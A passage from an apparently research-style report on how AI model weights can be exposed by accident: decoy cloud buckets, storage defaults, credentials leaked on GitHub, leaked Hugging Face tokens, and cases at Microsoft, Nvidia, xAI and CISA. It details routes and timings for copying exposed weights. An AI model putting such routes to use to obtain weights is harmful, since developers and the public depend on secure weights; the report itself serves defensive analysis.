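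The team ran a second experiment in October 2022, with 120 buckets named after 60 large American companies. Half of the companies had a vulnerability disclosure programme, which is a published way for outsiders to report security flaws. Buckets named after those companies drew about 18 addresses each, against 11 for the others. Rewards for reports may attract scanners, but companies with more to protect may also be more likely to have such a programme. Buckets named after technology companies drew 28 addresses each, the most of any sector. The two named after the chipmaker Nvidia drew 44 each.

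This time each bucket contained a text file with a server's address and password. The researchers changed the password every hour so that they could match each login attempt to a download. Visitors from 182 IP addresses downloaded the file, and eight parties made more than 3,000 attempts to log in to the server. The file included an instruction to add a three-digit number to the password, and three of the eight parties tried all 1,000 possibilities. The first login attempt came 16 days after the buckets went up, from a visitor who took under three minutes to list the bucket, download the file and try the login. Only one person emailed the supposed owner a warning, and that person later sent three more emails asking for a reward.

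Amazon warned the researchers about only four of the 232 buckets in the two experiments, and it began investigating at least some of those after a person complained, not because of an automatic check. In the Stratosphere study, which used its own decoys, strangers found them within 24 hours, but Amazon did not send its first warning for four months.

### How long there is before someone copies the file

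The decoys suggest that strangers find an open bucket with a well-known name within hours but take weeks to copy anything from it. The 78-day average can include only buckets from which someone took a file, and nobody downloaded anything from the buckets with harmless words or unpublished random names. So strangers take longer to copy files from a typical bucket, and may never do so.

The early days of an exposure seem to be much safer than the average wait of 78 days implies. If each of the 48 buckets named after organisations had the same chance of a download every day, the first download among them should have come within about two days. It came on day 27. An owner who notices a mistake within a day or two has a good chance of closing the bucket before anyone downloads the files.

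A frontier AI developer would probably have less time before someone found its exposed storage. Scanners would try its name early, its sector drew the most visitors in the experiments, and a folder of model weights is more tempting than a fake mail backup. The experiments also date from 2022, so the waits of several weeks may already be out of date. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) describes automated attackers that now search for cloud weaknesses at machine speed, including a bot that spent ten days probing major open-source projects.

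A random name helps protect a bucket as long as the name stays secret. Buckets whose random names the researchers never published drew about one visitor each in six months. But names leak through lookup records and published code, so Cable and colleagues advise owners to rely on permissions instead.

Owners often take longer than a few weeks to notice an exposure. Cable and colleagues reported ten serious exposures in December 2019, and half of the buckets were still public when they wrote their paper more than a year later. TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online* describes how the start-up WotNot took over two months to close a Google Cloud bucket after researchers first reported it. El Yadmani and colleagues notified owners of 160 working passwords and keys in open buckets, and the owners dealt with 95 of them.

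Owners may not act even on a warning left inside the bucket. Cable and colleagues found 4,769 public buckets in which someone scanning for open buckets had left a note telling the owner that strangers could write to it. In 46% of the buckets with such signs of intrusion, the owner kept uploading files, sometimes for years. Many of these owners probably had little at stake, and a frontier developer would surely respond faster to a report about its weights. But someone would still have to report the exposure, and most visitors to the decoys did not report them.

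### What safer defaults changed

A public access block is a setting that keeps a bucket or a whole account private even if another setting would open it. According to AWS's blog post *Heads-Up*, AWS introduced the block in 2018 and later made it the default for buckets that people created in the AWS web console. In April 2023 AWS extended the default to all new buckets, including those that scripts and other programs create.

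Since then, making a new bucket public has taken two steps. The owner must delete the block, which requires a separate permission, and then grant public access. AWS rejects any policy that grants public access while the block is on. Before the change, a script that created a bucket with the wrong policy could expose it in a single step.

Because the default changed on a known date, comparing exposure before and after is close to a natural experiment. The evidence from the years when customers mostly had to turn on the block themselves looks discouraging. Cable and colleagues tracked the share of public AWS buckets that let strangers write to them, delete files or change permissions. That share dipped in 2017 and 2018, around the time AWS launched a tool for detecting sensitive data in public buckets, but it soon rose again and was higher in 2020, even though the block had been available for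 two years.

Datadog found 1.5% of S3 buckets public in its 2023 edition and 1.48% in 2024, while the share covered by a public access block rose from 73% to 79%. These figures can't show how exposure changed from before AWS's new default to after it, because the 2023 edition came out in November, seven months after AWS had finished making the change. They show only how far the new default had spread among existing buckets in one more year.

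The public share should fall slowly because the default block on public access applies only to new buckets. A bucket made public in 2016 stays public until its owner acts. If new buckets made up a fifth of the total by 2024 and none of them were public, the public share would have fallen only from 1.5% to 1.2%. It fell less than that, which suggests that there were fewer new buckets or that owners removed the block from some of them. Changes in Datadog's customer base could also have hidden a small decline.

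Some owners also make their buckets public on purpose. Datadog accepts that this can be legitimate, but it recommends that companies deliver material such as website images through a content delivery network, a service that distributes copies of web files. Default settings should not prevent owners from intentionally making files public.

The coverage figures suggest that deliberate publication is a large part of the explanation. A block keeps a bucket private, so all the public buckets must be among those without one. In 2023, 27% of buckets had no block, and 5.6% of those were public (1.5 ÷ 27). In 2024, 21% had no block, and the same calculation gives 7.0%. This share rose because the block had spread mostly to buckets that were already private, which is what one would expect if most owners of public buckets wanted them open or had forgotten about them.

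So the default could have prevented many mistakes even though the share of public buckets stayed flat, if the number of deliberate and forgotten public buckets stayed about the same. A proper test would compare buckets created just before April 2023 with those created just after, and separate mistakes from deliberate publication, but Datadog's figures make neither distinction.

Azure stores files in containers, its equivalent of buckets, and each container belongs to a storage account. Microsoft began to block public access by default on storage accounts created after November 2023, between Datadog's two measurements. The share of containers that were public fell from 5% to 2.6%, and by September 2024 a block on public access covered 42% of containers. The share of public buckets on AWS, where the default had already changed, hardly moved over the same year.

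That contrast is some evidence that the default works, and Datadog credits Microsoft's change with much of the increase in protection. But the change is very unlikely to explain the whole drop in public containers, from 5% to 2.6% within a year. New private containers alone would have had to nearly double the total number of containers to lower the share that much. Some owners probably also closed old containers to the public, or Datadog gained more careful customers.

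Datadog's November 2026 edition reports on the use of data perimeters, which are rules that admit only requests from trusted accounts or networks, but does not give the share of buckets that are public. On AWS, 55% of organisations now use a data perimeter somewhere, up from 40% in 2025. Most of them write the rules bucket by bucket, and only 2.3% use service control policies, which can apply a rule to all of a company's accounts at once. With bucket-by-bucket rules, engineers have to remember to protect each new bucket they create, so an organisation in the 55% can still have buckets with no perimeter.

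### Volume did not keep 302.ai's files private

A case from October 2026 suggests that a company could leave a frontier model open to the public by accident, despite the model's size. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found 17.6 million files in a public Azure bucket belonging to 302.ai, a company that resells access to other developers' models. The files totaled 22.72 terabytes, more than 14 times the size of Kimi K3, the largest of the published models compared earlier.

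Images, videos and audio made up nearly all of the data, by volume, in 302.ai's exposed storage bucket. The bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth, and documents about the development of language models. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not be sure how the files had become public. It is also unclear whether the storage account was older than Microsoft's safer default or someone had switched that protection off.

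The amount of data was no obstacle, because opening a bucket doesn't require moving any files. They had presumably built up there over months or years of ordinary use, and one setting can expose 20 terabytes as easily as 20 kilobytes. Most of 302.ai's files were small, about 1.3 megabytes on average, but open storage also contains single files as large as a frontier model. El Yadmani and colleagues sampled 400 open Azure buckets in March 2024, and the largest file they found was 2 terabytes.

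Cybernews found no sign that anyone with bad intentions had downloaded the files that 302.ai left open, and the company took them offline after the researchers contacted it. Downloading all of them would have taken a stranger about 50 hours at 1 gigabit per second. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take only three and a half hours at that speed, so its developer would have far less time to notice the download.

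## Credentials leaked in code

A correctly configured bucket will still serve its files to anyone with the right credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a person or program into a system. Programmers often publish credentials by accident, because programs need them to run and many programmers keep their code on public websites.

### From a commit to a working login

The largest of these websites is GitHub. It stores code in repositories, which are project folders that keep a record of every saved change, or commit. Programmers upload commits by "pushing" them to GitHub. Suppose an engineer writes a script that reads files from a company's cloud storage. The script needs a key, so the engineer pastes one into the code or a settings file beside it. If the engineer then pushes the whole folder to a public repository, the key is uploaded too.

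Deleting a leaked key from the code doesn't undo the leak, because the repository's history still contains the old version. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) tracked leaked keys on GitHub and found that some owners removed the key, but none of them rewrote the history to erase it. To stop a leaked key from working, its owner has to revoke it through the service that issued it.

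Until then, anyone who finds the key can log in as the engineer. A public access block doesn't stop them, because the request comes from an account that has permission. This route involves both accident and theft, since the engineer publishes the key by mistake but a stranger has to decide to log in with it. An egress limit can't stop the key from leaking, because a key is far too short, but it could slow down the theft of the weights.

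Strangers can find keys in code much faster than they can find open buckets, because they have to guess bucket names, whereas GitHub publishes a live feed of changes to public repositories. Meli and colleagues uploaded a piece of text once a minute for a day and timed how long it took to appear in GitHub's search results. The median was 20 seconds. They also found that a single account, searching every half hour within GitHub's limits, could see about 99% of the new files that matched their searches. Dylan Ayrey, who created the key-finding tool TruffleHog, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that his company has evidence of attackers watching the feed.

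Some services require two credentials, but this adds less protection than it could because programmers tend to keep them together. Meli and colleagues collected files from live searches, and at least 80% of those containing one part of such a pair had another part within five lines.

### How many keys leak

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Keys for AI services made up 1,275,105 of them, up 81%. GitGuardian sells tools for detecting leaked credentials, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers.

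Most of the overall increase in leaked secrets reflects the growth of public code. Programmers made 1.94 billion public commits in 2025, 42.7% more than the year before. The leak rate works out at 14.8 secrets per 1,000 commits, down slightly from about 15.7 in 2024.

The academic study by Meli and colleagues provides a check on GitGuardian's numbers. The researchers searched new GitHub files for almost six months, from October 2017 to April 2018, and also scanned a snapshot of 3.4 million open-source repositories. They found 201,642 different secrets. Two reviewers examined a random sample of 240 in context, and a third settled disagreements. From this sample, the team estimated that 89% of all the secrets were sensitive. The rest were mostly things like test keys, which don't need to be private.

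Meli and colleagues' live search found about 1,800 new secrets on a typical day, while GitGuardian's 2025 total averaged about 78,000 a day. Growth explains some of the gap, since the yearly number of public commits nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025. Much of the rest probably comes from what each team counted. Meli and colleagues looked for only 19 kinds of key, all with distinctive formats, and left out passwords because they are hard to detect reliably. GitGuardian includes passwords and other "generic" secrets, which made up 44.6% of its 2025 total, and uses machine learning to filter out false alarms.

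The two studies are closer on the share of repositories affected. In the 2018 snapshot, 1.5% of repositories contained at least one likely key. GitGuardian found a secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored in 2025, a plausible figure given its broader definition of a secret.

Internal repositories, which normally only a company's staff can see, are much worse. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of them and thinks programmers are less careful when they don't expect outsiders to see their code. It presumably scans only its customers' internal code, so these companies may not be typical. Even so, an intruder who gets into a company's code has a good chance of finding credentials for other systems.

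GitGuardian also searched for privately run code servers and stores of packaged software that their owners had left open to the internet. It found thousands, which together contained 80,000 credentials, and about 10,000 of those still worked. One wrong setting on a code server can therefore give outsiders access to other systems, even if those systems are configured correctly.

Credentials also leak outside code. About 28% of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded inside companies were found only in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira, where staff paste keys while rushing to fix something. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of those incidents as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code.

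Owners are often slow to remove or revoke leaked keys. Of the keys that Meli and colleagues monitored, 6% disappeared from view within an hour of detection and 19% within 16 days. GitGuardian's findings are more worrying, because it tests whether leaked credentials still work. Of those it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. So a credential that still worked at the start of 2025 had about a nine in ten chance of working a year later. GitGuardian blames the difficulty of replacing a credential that several systems share, since revoking it may break all of them.

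Many programmers have seen a leak at first hand. Researchers surveyed 109 developers for *Pushed by Accident*, and 30.3% said they had encountered one.

### Commits made with Claude Code

GitGuardian reports that commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2% in 2025, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. It identifies the Claude Code commits by a line in their records that names Claude as a co-author.

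Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for human programmers, and fell to 13 by December, when the two were about equal. These monthly figures don't fit the yearly average of 3.2%, or 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, which is higher than the August peak. More than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, so even if every other month had matched August, the average would have been only about 26. GitGuardian must have counted something differently in the two sets of figures, so the true size of the gap between Claude Code and human programmers is uncertain.

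Commit length could explain much of the difference in leak rates. From April, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as a human one, and so about twice as many chances to include a key. Per line, the rates may have been nearly the same. GitGuardian also says that commit lengths had evened out by the end of the year, as the leak rates had, although elsewhere it describes Claude Code commits as consistently larger.

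The tool's users may also have been different. In a press release, GitGuardian (2026) suggests that less experienced developers may lack security awareness and ignore the AI's warnings. Meli and colleagues found only a weak link between experience and leaks, but they measured experience by GitHub activity. They also did their study years before people with no training could build an app by describing it.

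Those people may also have been building different things. An app that relies on AI services needs keys for them. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools, and GitGuardian found that popular MCP setup guides, including official ones, often tell users to put keys directly in a configuration file. It counted 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 worked. A person following those guides could easily make the same mistake without any AI help.

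Claude Code may still contribute to the gap. Its leak rate fell around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September 2025, and GitGuardian thinks better models or better workflows may have helped. But Claude Code commits also grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so most of the December users can't have been among the earliest ones. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", since developers decide what to publish. A fairer test would compare commits of the same length by the same programmers, with and without Claude Code.

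### Keys that opened AI models

Depending on its permissions, a leaked key may let a stranger ask a model questions, download its weights or replace them with altered ones. The owner can cut off access by revoking the key, and can restore altered files from a clean copy, but can't recall downloaded weights.

The clearest evidence on weights comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and store private ones. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes a search of GitHub and Hugging Face by the company Lasso Security in November 2023. The researchers looked for text in the format of a Hugging Face token, then used Hugging Face's own service to check which tokens worked and what each one allowed. They found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google.

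Of these tokens, 655 had permission to change files, and 77 of those could change files belonging to organisations. The researchers could have altered Meta's Llama 2, as well as the Bloom and Pythia models. To prove it, they created a new model entry called "test" in Meta's account. An attacker could have replaced the weights with a harmful version, which people would then have downloaded from a source they trusted. The weights' secrecy was not at stake, because Meta and the makers of Bloom and Pythia had already released them.

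The tokens also gave access to private weights. Lanyado counts more than 10,000 private models that the researchers could have taken. They downloaded one of Microsoft's using an old type of token that still allowed downloads, although Hugging Face had announced it was retiring that type. Many of the private models were probably small or adapted from public ones, and there is no sign that any was a closed frontier model. Meta, Google, Microsoft and many of the other organisations revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them.

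For its 2025 *Exposure Report*, the cloud security company Wiz examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. It found verified leaks at 65% of the listed companies with a presence on GitHub. Wiz searched places that ordinary scans miss, including old versions of code, deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal accounts. One company with no public repositories of its own still had a leak.

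At one company that Wiz doesn't name, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. Keys belonging to the company's employees also exposed the training data for many private models. Wiz doesn't say whether someone could have used the token to change the models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies never reached the right people or got no reply.

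Wiz searched each company's whole GitHub history, so the 65% of companies with leaks is not a yearly rate. If those histories covered five years on average and the risk was the same each year, about 19% of companies would have a first detectable leak in any one year. If they covered two years, the figure would be 41%. Most of the leaked keys presumably didn't give access to model weights, so the yearly chance of exposing private models this way must be much lower.

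The two leaks at Elon Musk's company xAI involved more advanced models but gave less access to them. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in May that a member of xAI's technical staff had published a key on GitHub that let anyone send questions to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, including unreleased versions of Grok and one apparently trained on data from SpaceX. GitGuardian had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

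In July, Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, published another xAI key. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the key let anyone interact with more than four dozen models. Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* puts the number at 52 or more and says they included the latest version of Grok.

| Leak | Could a stranger use the models? | Could they download private weights? | Could they change the models? |
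|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face tokens, 2023 | Yes, after downloading them | Yes, for more than 10,000 models | Yes, including Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia |
| Unnamed company in Wiz's study, 2025 | Yes, after downloading them | Apparently, for about 1,000 models | Not stated |
| xAI, spring 2025 | Yes, at least 60 | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| xAI, July 2025 | Yes, at least 52 | No sign of it | No sign of it |

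The xAI leaks show how easily staff or outside users can publish a key to a frontier developer's systems, but they aren't evidence that such keys give access to model weights. The Hugging Face cases show that ordinary tokens can give access to weights when developers store the weights on a service built for sharing. An estimate of the risk to closed frontier models should include leaked credentials only if they can be used to read the weight files.

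### A contractor's cloud keys

A case from May 2026 shows how much access one person can expose. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American computer networks, had kept a public GitHub repository named "Private-CISA". The repository contained administrator keys to three accounts on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work, and passwords for dozens of internal systems.

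GitHub normally blocks such uploads, but the contractor had switched the protection off. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant who examined the files, suspects the contractor was using the repository to copy work between an office laptop and a home computer. If so, the contractor meant to upload the files but probably not to make them public. For CISA, the exposure was still accidental, since the agency never intended the files to leave its systems.

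The repository was public for about six months. According to a July report by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), GitGuardian sent nine automated warnings and got no answer before one of its researchers asked a journalist for help. The AWS keys then kept working for 48 hours, which would be ample time to copy a frontier model's weights.

Another of the leaked keys gave full access to all the code in one of the agency's GitHub accounts. Ayrey told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker could have used it to read private code, steal further secrets and take over the systems that automatically build and test software. The key still worked on 20 May, five days after CISA learned of the leak. CISA eventually took its whole development environment offline and reset its credentials, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

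Based on its logs, CISA says that the leak exposed no customer or mission data and that nobody used the credentials outside its own environments. Caturegli had tested the AWS keys to see whether they worked, so this doesn't mean that no outsider ever logged in. But because it had detailed logs, the agency could at least investigate what had happened.

### What push protection stops

The safeguard that the contractor switched off is called push protection. When a programmer pushes code, GitHub checks it for known key formats and blocks the upload if it finds a match. The programmer can then remove the key or override the block.

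GitHub began testing push protection in April 2022 and made it generally available in May 2023, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about GitHub's new push protection changes*. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) says that all users of its cloud service could turn it on from August 2023, and that GitHub began making it the default for everyone pushing to a public repository at the end of February 2024.

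GitHub also has a separate setting for each repository. From March 2024, it was on by default for new public repositories belonging to personal accounts (GitHub, *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default*, 2024). The change didn't apply to existing repositories or to new ones belonging to organisations, and an administrator could turn the setting off.

In 2024 the system recognised more than 200 types of key from over 180 companies, according to the technology journalist Paul Krill. It works best for keys with a fixed format, such as Amazon's, whose IDs start with the same four letters. A password can be almost any text, so comparing formats will rarely catch one. GitHub also needs time to add keys from new services. As an example of this delay, GitGuardian cites the 113,000 keys it found in 2025 for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

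The default also covers only public repositories, so it does little about the many secrets in internal code. A check on new uploads cannot remove the keys Wiz found in old versions and deleted copies.

In 2025 GitHub said that push protection had blocked millions of secrets since it became the default. GitGuardian's figures imply that about 21 million new secrets still became public in 2024. If "millions" means 2 to 9 million over roughly a year, push protection stopped about 9% to 30% of the secrets that would otherwise have become public. The range is rough because some blocked secrets may have been harmless and the two companies count secrets differently.

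There seems to be no public figure for how often users override a block. The number of blocked secrets doesn't show this, because a programmer may override a block after it is counted. The rate matters because some people will override a warning they believe is a false alarm, and others, like CISA's contractor, will turn the whole feature off.

Companies can prevent some of this. James Wilson, an editor at the security podcast Risky Business, said an organisation can stop its staff from disabling push protection in the projects it manages on GitHub. But MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the CISA files were on the contractor's personal account. The agency's policies didn't apply there. Wilson's co-host Adam Boileau doubted that any technical control could stop people from opening personal accounts and putting work files in them.

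## Mistakes made while publishing models

When a developer publishes a model, its staff put the weights where anyone can download them. If they pick the wrong folder, or share the right one through a link that also gives access to other files, they can publish private files along with the model. Only developers that publish weights face this risk, but they include some that keep their best models closed, such as OpenAI, which published gpt-oss-120b, and Google, which publishes the Gemma series.

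The public cases closest to an accidental exposure of closed weights are two mistakes at Microsoft and one at Nvidia, each made while the company was sharing a model it meant to make public.

### A download link that opened a whole storage account

Microsoft's AI researchers used a public GitHub repository, "robust-models-transfer", to share code and models for image recognition. The repository included a link for downloading the models from an Azure storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link also gave access to everything else in the account, including 38 terabytes of private files.

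The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a string of characters that works as a key. Whoever creates a token chooses what it opens, what its holder may do there and when it expires. The researchers created one that granted far more access than a download needs.

| Setting | What the downloads needed | What the link allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The published model files | Every container in the account |
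| Permissions | Reading | Full control, including overwriting and deleting |
| Expiry | As long as the models were on offer | Until 6 October 2051 |

The private files included backups of two employees' work computers. In the backups, Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) describes the two as former employees and concludes that the exposure put no customer data or other internal services at risk. It doesn't explain why the passwords were harmless, but perhaps they stopped working when the two people left.

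Neither company mentions unreleased model weights among the private files, but if the researchers had kept any in that account, anyone with the link could have copied them. Microsoft calls it an "internal storage account", so the team was apparently serving public downloads from an account that also held colleagues' own files. Wiz points out that a separate account for the public files would have limited the damage.

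An intruder with full control could also have replaced the published models, as the leaked Hugging Face tokens would have allowed with Llama 2. Microsoft's model files were in a format that can run code when loaded, so a replacement could have attacked the computer of anyone who downloaded it.

Wiz dates the link's first appearance on GitHub to 20 July 2020. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the token two days later, 1,069 days (almost three years) after the link first appeared. The private files may have been exposed for less time, because Wiz doesn't say when the backups arrived in the account or whether the link gave as much access at first as it did at the end.

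The exposure nearly ended much sooner, because the original token was due to expire on 5 October 2021, after 442 days. The next day someone extended it by 30 years, probably because the download had stopped working. That person either did not check what the link gave access to or did not notice the problem.

### Why nobody noticed the link

The researchers used an account SAS token, which Wiz calls the most popular of Azure's several kinds. When an engineer creates one, their browser fetches the storage account's master key and signs the token on their own computer. Azure keeps no record of the token, so an administrator can't list existing tokens, see how much access they grant or find out who has them.

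The account's settings did not reveal the exposure either, because the account was private. The scans researchers use to count open buckets would have recorded it as closed, and so would an audit of the company's public access settings. Surveys of open storage therefore miss this kind of exposure, and there seems to be no count of how many such links are in circulation. Wiz says only that organisations often give them very long or unlimited lifetimes.

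An owner can look for tokens in logs of the requests people make with them. But the owner has to turn on and pay for logging separately for each storage account, and unused tokens never appear in the logs. Microsoft doesn't say whether this account had such logs, or whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link to browse the account. The public record shows that the private files were exposed for almost three years, but not whether strangers copied them.

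Microsoft regularly rescans the full history of its public repositories for leaked credentials, and this system had found the link that Wiz later reported. Microsoft says the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. It has fixed the cause but doesn't describe it. One plausible explanation is that the link looked legitimate, since the researchers had deliberately put it in a public repository for people to use.

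A second check, GitHub's secret scanning, already looked for SAS links, but the test Microsoft supplied for it flagged only links that pointed to sensitive content, such as disk images and private keys. The researchers' link pointed to a public model, but its token also gave access to other files, which a check of the link's target would not reveal. Microsoft has since widened the test to cover any token that has excessive permissions or lasts too long.

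Microsoft and Wiz disagree about how much the tool was to blame. Microsoft writes that there was no vulnerability in Azure Storage or in SAS tokens, which like other secrets need careful handling. Wiz advises against using account tokens for any outside sharing, because mistakes in creating them so easily go unnoticed. Wiz sells software for finding such problems, but its argument is stronger here. Microsoft recommends that SAS links last an hour or less, but a download link in a public repository has to work for as long as the models are on offer. The researchers needed a permanent link, which left the token's scope as the main protection for everything else in the account.

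Revoking a token of this type is also awkward, because the owner has to replace the master key, which breaks every other link signed with it. Microsoft notes that owners can revoke access to a single container without replacing the key, but only if they tied the token to a stored policy in advance, and Wiz says account tokens don't allow this. In this case Microsoft cut off access within two days of the report, and a new download link appeared on GitHub 13 days after that. An owner that depended on many such links might have taken longer to cut off access.

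### The wrong folder at Nvidia

Winkler reports in *Innovative and almost completely open-source*, a review for the German technology site heise, that an Nvidia employee accidentally uploaded a parent directory (the folder containing the intended one) to Hugging Face shortly before the company released its Nemotron 3 Nano model on 15 December 2025. A reader spotted the upload, so Reddit users learned of the model before Nvidia announced it.

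Winkler doesn't say what the directory held, how long it stayed public or whether it contained a working copy of the model. A folder one level up might hold only notes and test scripts, or it might hold several versions of the weights. An interrupted upload can also leave out files needed to run the model.

If the weights were there, even a brief exposure could have been long enough for someone to take them. Nemotron 3 Nano has 31.6 billion parameters, which fill about 63 gigabytes at two bytes each. Downloading that much takes a little over eight minutes at 1 gigabit per second. Nvidia also made a version with one byte per parameter, which would take about four minutes.

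The consequences would have been small in any case. NVIDIA (2025) announced Nemotron 3 as a family of open models in three sizes, so an early copy of Nano would have done little more than spoil the company's surprise. A leak of the two larger models, Super and Ultra, which were not yet out, would have mattered more to Nvidia. But it planned to publish those too, and there is no sign that they were in the directory.

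This kind of mistake can happen with Hugging Face's command for uploading a folder and everything inside it. Hugging Face's guide to the command uses a single dot to mean the current folder, so an engineer who runs it from one level too high uploads the neighbouring folders too. Winkler doesn't say which method the Nvidia employee used, but most upload tools that accept a folder would allow the same mistake. The size of the upload is only a partial safeguard, since people who publish models expect their uploads to be huge and slow.

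The case also suggests that outsiders find a mistake on Hugging Face more easily than one in cloud storage. The strangers who visited researchers' decoy buckets had to guess each bucket's name. On Hugging Face, a developer's public repositories appear on its page and in search results, and enthusiasts look there for signs of the next release. If a well-known developer uploads something publicly, somebody will almost certainly notice.

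### Who can see a new repository on Hugging Face

Whether an upload becomes public depends first on the repository it goes to. According to Hugging Face's introductory guide, users who create a repository through the website choose whether it is public or private when they fill in the form.

A programmer can create a Hugging Face repository in code without choosing whether it is public or private. The basic example in Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* specifies only a name, and making the repository private requires an extra instruction. Without that instruction, the default of the organisation that owns the repository applies. A comment in Hugging Face's code for creating repositories describes that default as "typically public, except for some Enterprise organizations".

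The upload command automatically creates a repository if none exists under the given name. An engineer at an organisation with the usual default could therefore mistype a name and, with a single command, create a new public repository and fill it with files, without being asked who should have access. Hugging Face also lists privacy as optional for its separate tool for uploading kernels (small programs that speed up calculations on AI chips).

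At least one user has misunderstood these defaults. In a post titled *Bug* on Hugging Face's forum, the user describes seeing an option about public sharing when signing up, then uploading a model from the command line and being surprised to find it in the public search index. The user could find no way to change this.

Organisations that pay for a Team or Enterprise plan can change the default. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lists three choices:

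- "Public by default" makes new repositories public.
- "Private by default" makes new repositories private.
- "Private only" forces every new repository to be private, and only the organisation's administrators can then change its visibility.

The difference between the two private settings matters for a developer of closed models. Under "private by default", an engineer can presumably still choose to publish alone. "Private only" requires an administrator's involvement, so a mistake in a command can't make a new repository public unless an administrator makes it.

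Neither setting would necessarily have prevented the mistakes at Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft's repository was meant to be public, and the private files were not in it. If the Nvidia employee pushed the directory to a repository that was already public, the default for new repositories would not have mattered. Hugging Face warns that changing to "private by default" does not affect existing repositories. An organisation's settings presumably apply only to its own repositories, so an engineer who uploads to a personal account by mistake would get that account's default.

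GitHub chose a different default for company staff. Since July 2020, people who sign in through their organisation's login system and create a repository on the website find "private" already selected (GitHub, *Default visibility for new repositories*, 2020). GitHub said it wanted to keep sensitive company data from reaching public repositories unintentionally. Hugging Face has a reason to be more open, because many of its users go there to publish, but this openness makes it a riskier place for a company to keep models that it doesn't want to publish.

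According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, private repositories don't appear in other users' search results, and an outsider who tries the address gets a "not found" error and can't copy the files. Members of the organisation can still see them, however, and the owner can switch a repository between public and private at any time. The weights' privacy therefore depends on that setting and on the security of every member's credentials. In 2023, Lasso Security found some members' credentials in public code.

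Developers can also "gate" a repository by requiring people to share their username and email address to get the files. If approval is automatic, the developer can see who has taken a copy, but almost anyone can still get one.

### WizardLM-2 and the missed test

A release can go wrong even if the files and settings are what the engineers intended. On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 on GitHub and Hugging Face, then withdrew it within hours. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team wrote that it had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing. The team had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new release process.

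Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a report in The Information, based on an employee familiar with the process, that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. The board tested whether models could do harmful tasks, such as creating violent content. The researchers could upload the weights without the board's approval, and Hugging Face had no way of knowing that Microsoft required a test, so the rule evidently depended on people remembering it.

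The researchers wanted the repository to be public, so this was not a misconfiguration in the usual sense. But the company had not yet agreed, and from its point of view the weights became public by mistake. The same thing could happen at a developer with both open and closed models if people there can upload weights without anyone's approval.

Withdrawing the model did very little to stop its spread. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, had begun offering it under another name, "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", at almost the same time as Microsoft was taking it down.

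That name reflected the model's origin, since Microsoft's researchers had made WizardLM-2 by further training Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from Mistral with 141 billion parameters. A model of that size fills about 282 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Copying it takes around 38 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, so a few hours were plenty of time to download it. The harm was limited because anyone could already download Mixtral-8x22B.

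People who follow open models often keep copies. For example, after Microsoft's *Mage-Flow* model disappeared from Hugging Face, someone who had archived the files re-uploaded them so that they would "stay reachable for research". The uploader didn't say why the model was removed, so the removal isn't evidence of an error at Microsoft.

A closed frontier model would attract even more people, though they would have to be more careful about sharing it. The Mage-Flow uploader relied on the model's open licence, which lets anyone redistribute it, but nobody would have a licence for weights that a developer exposed by accident. Hugging Face and GitHub would probably remove copies if the developer asked, so people would have to pass the model on directly, for example over file-sharing networks.

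### Leaks by people who were allowed to have the weights

The best-known leaks of language models began with recipients who already had permission. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the files. The person's identity isn't public, but the most likely source is someone Meta had approved or someone who got the files from an approved recipient.

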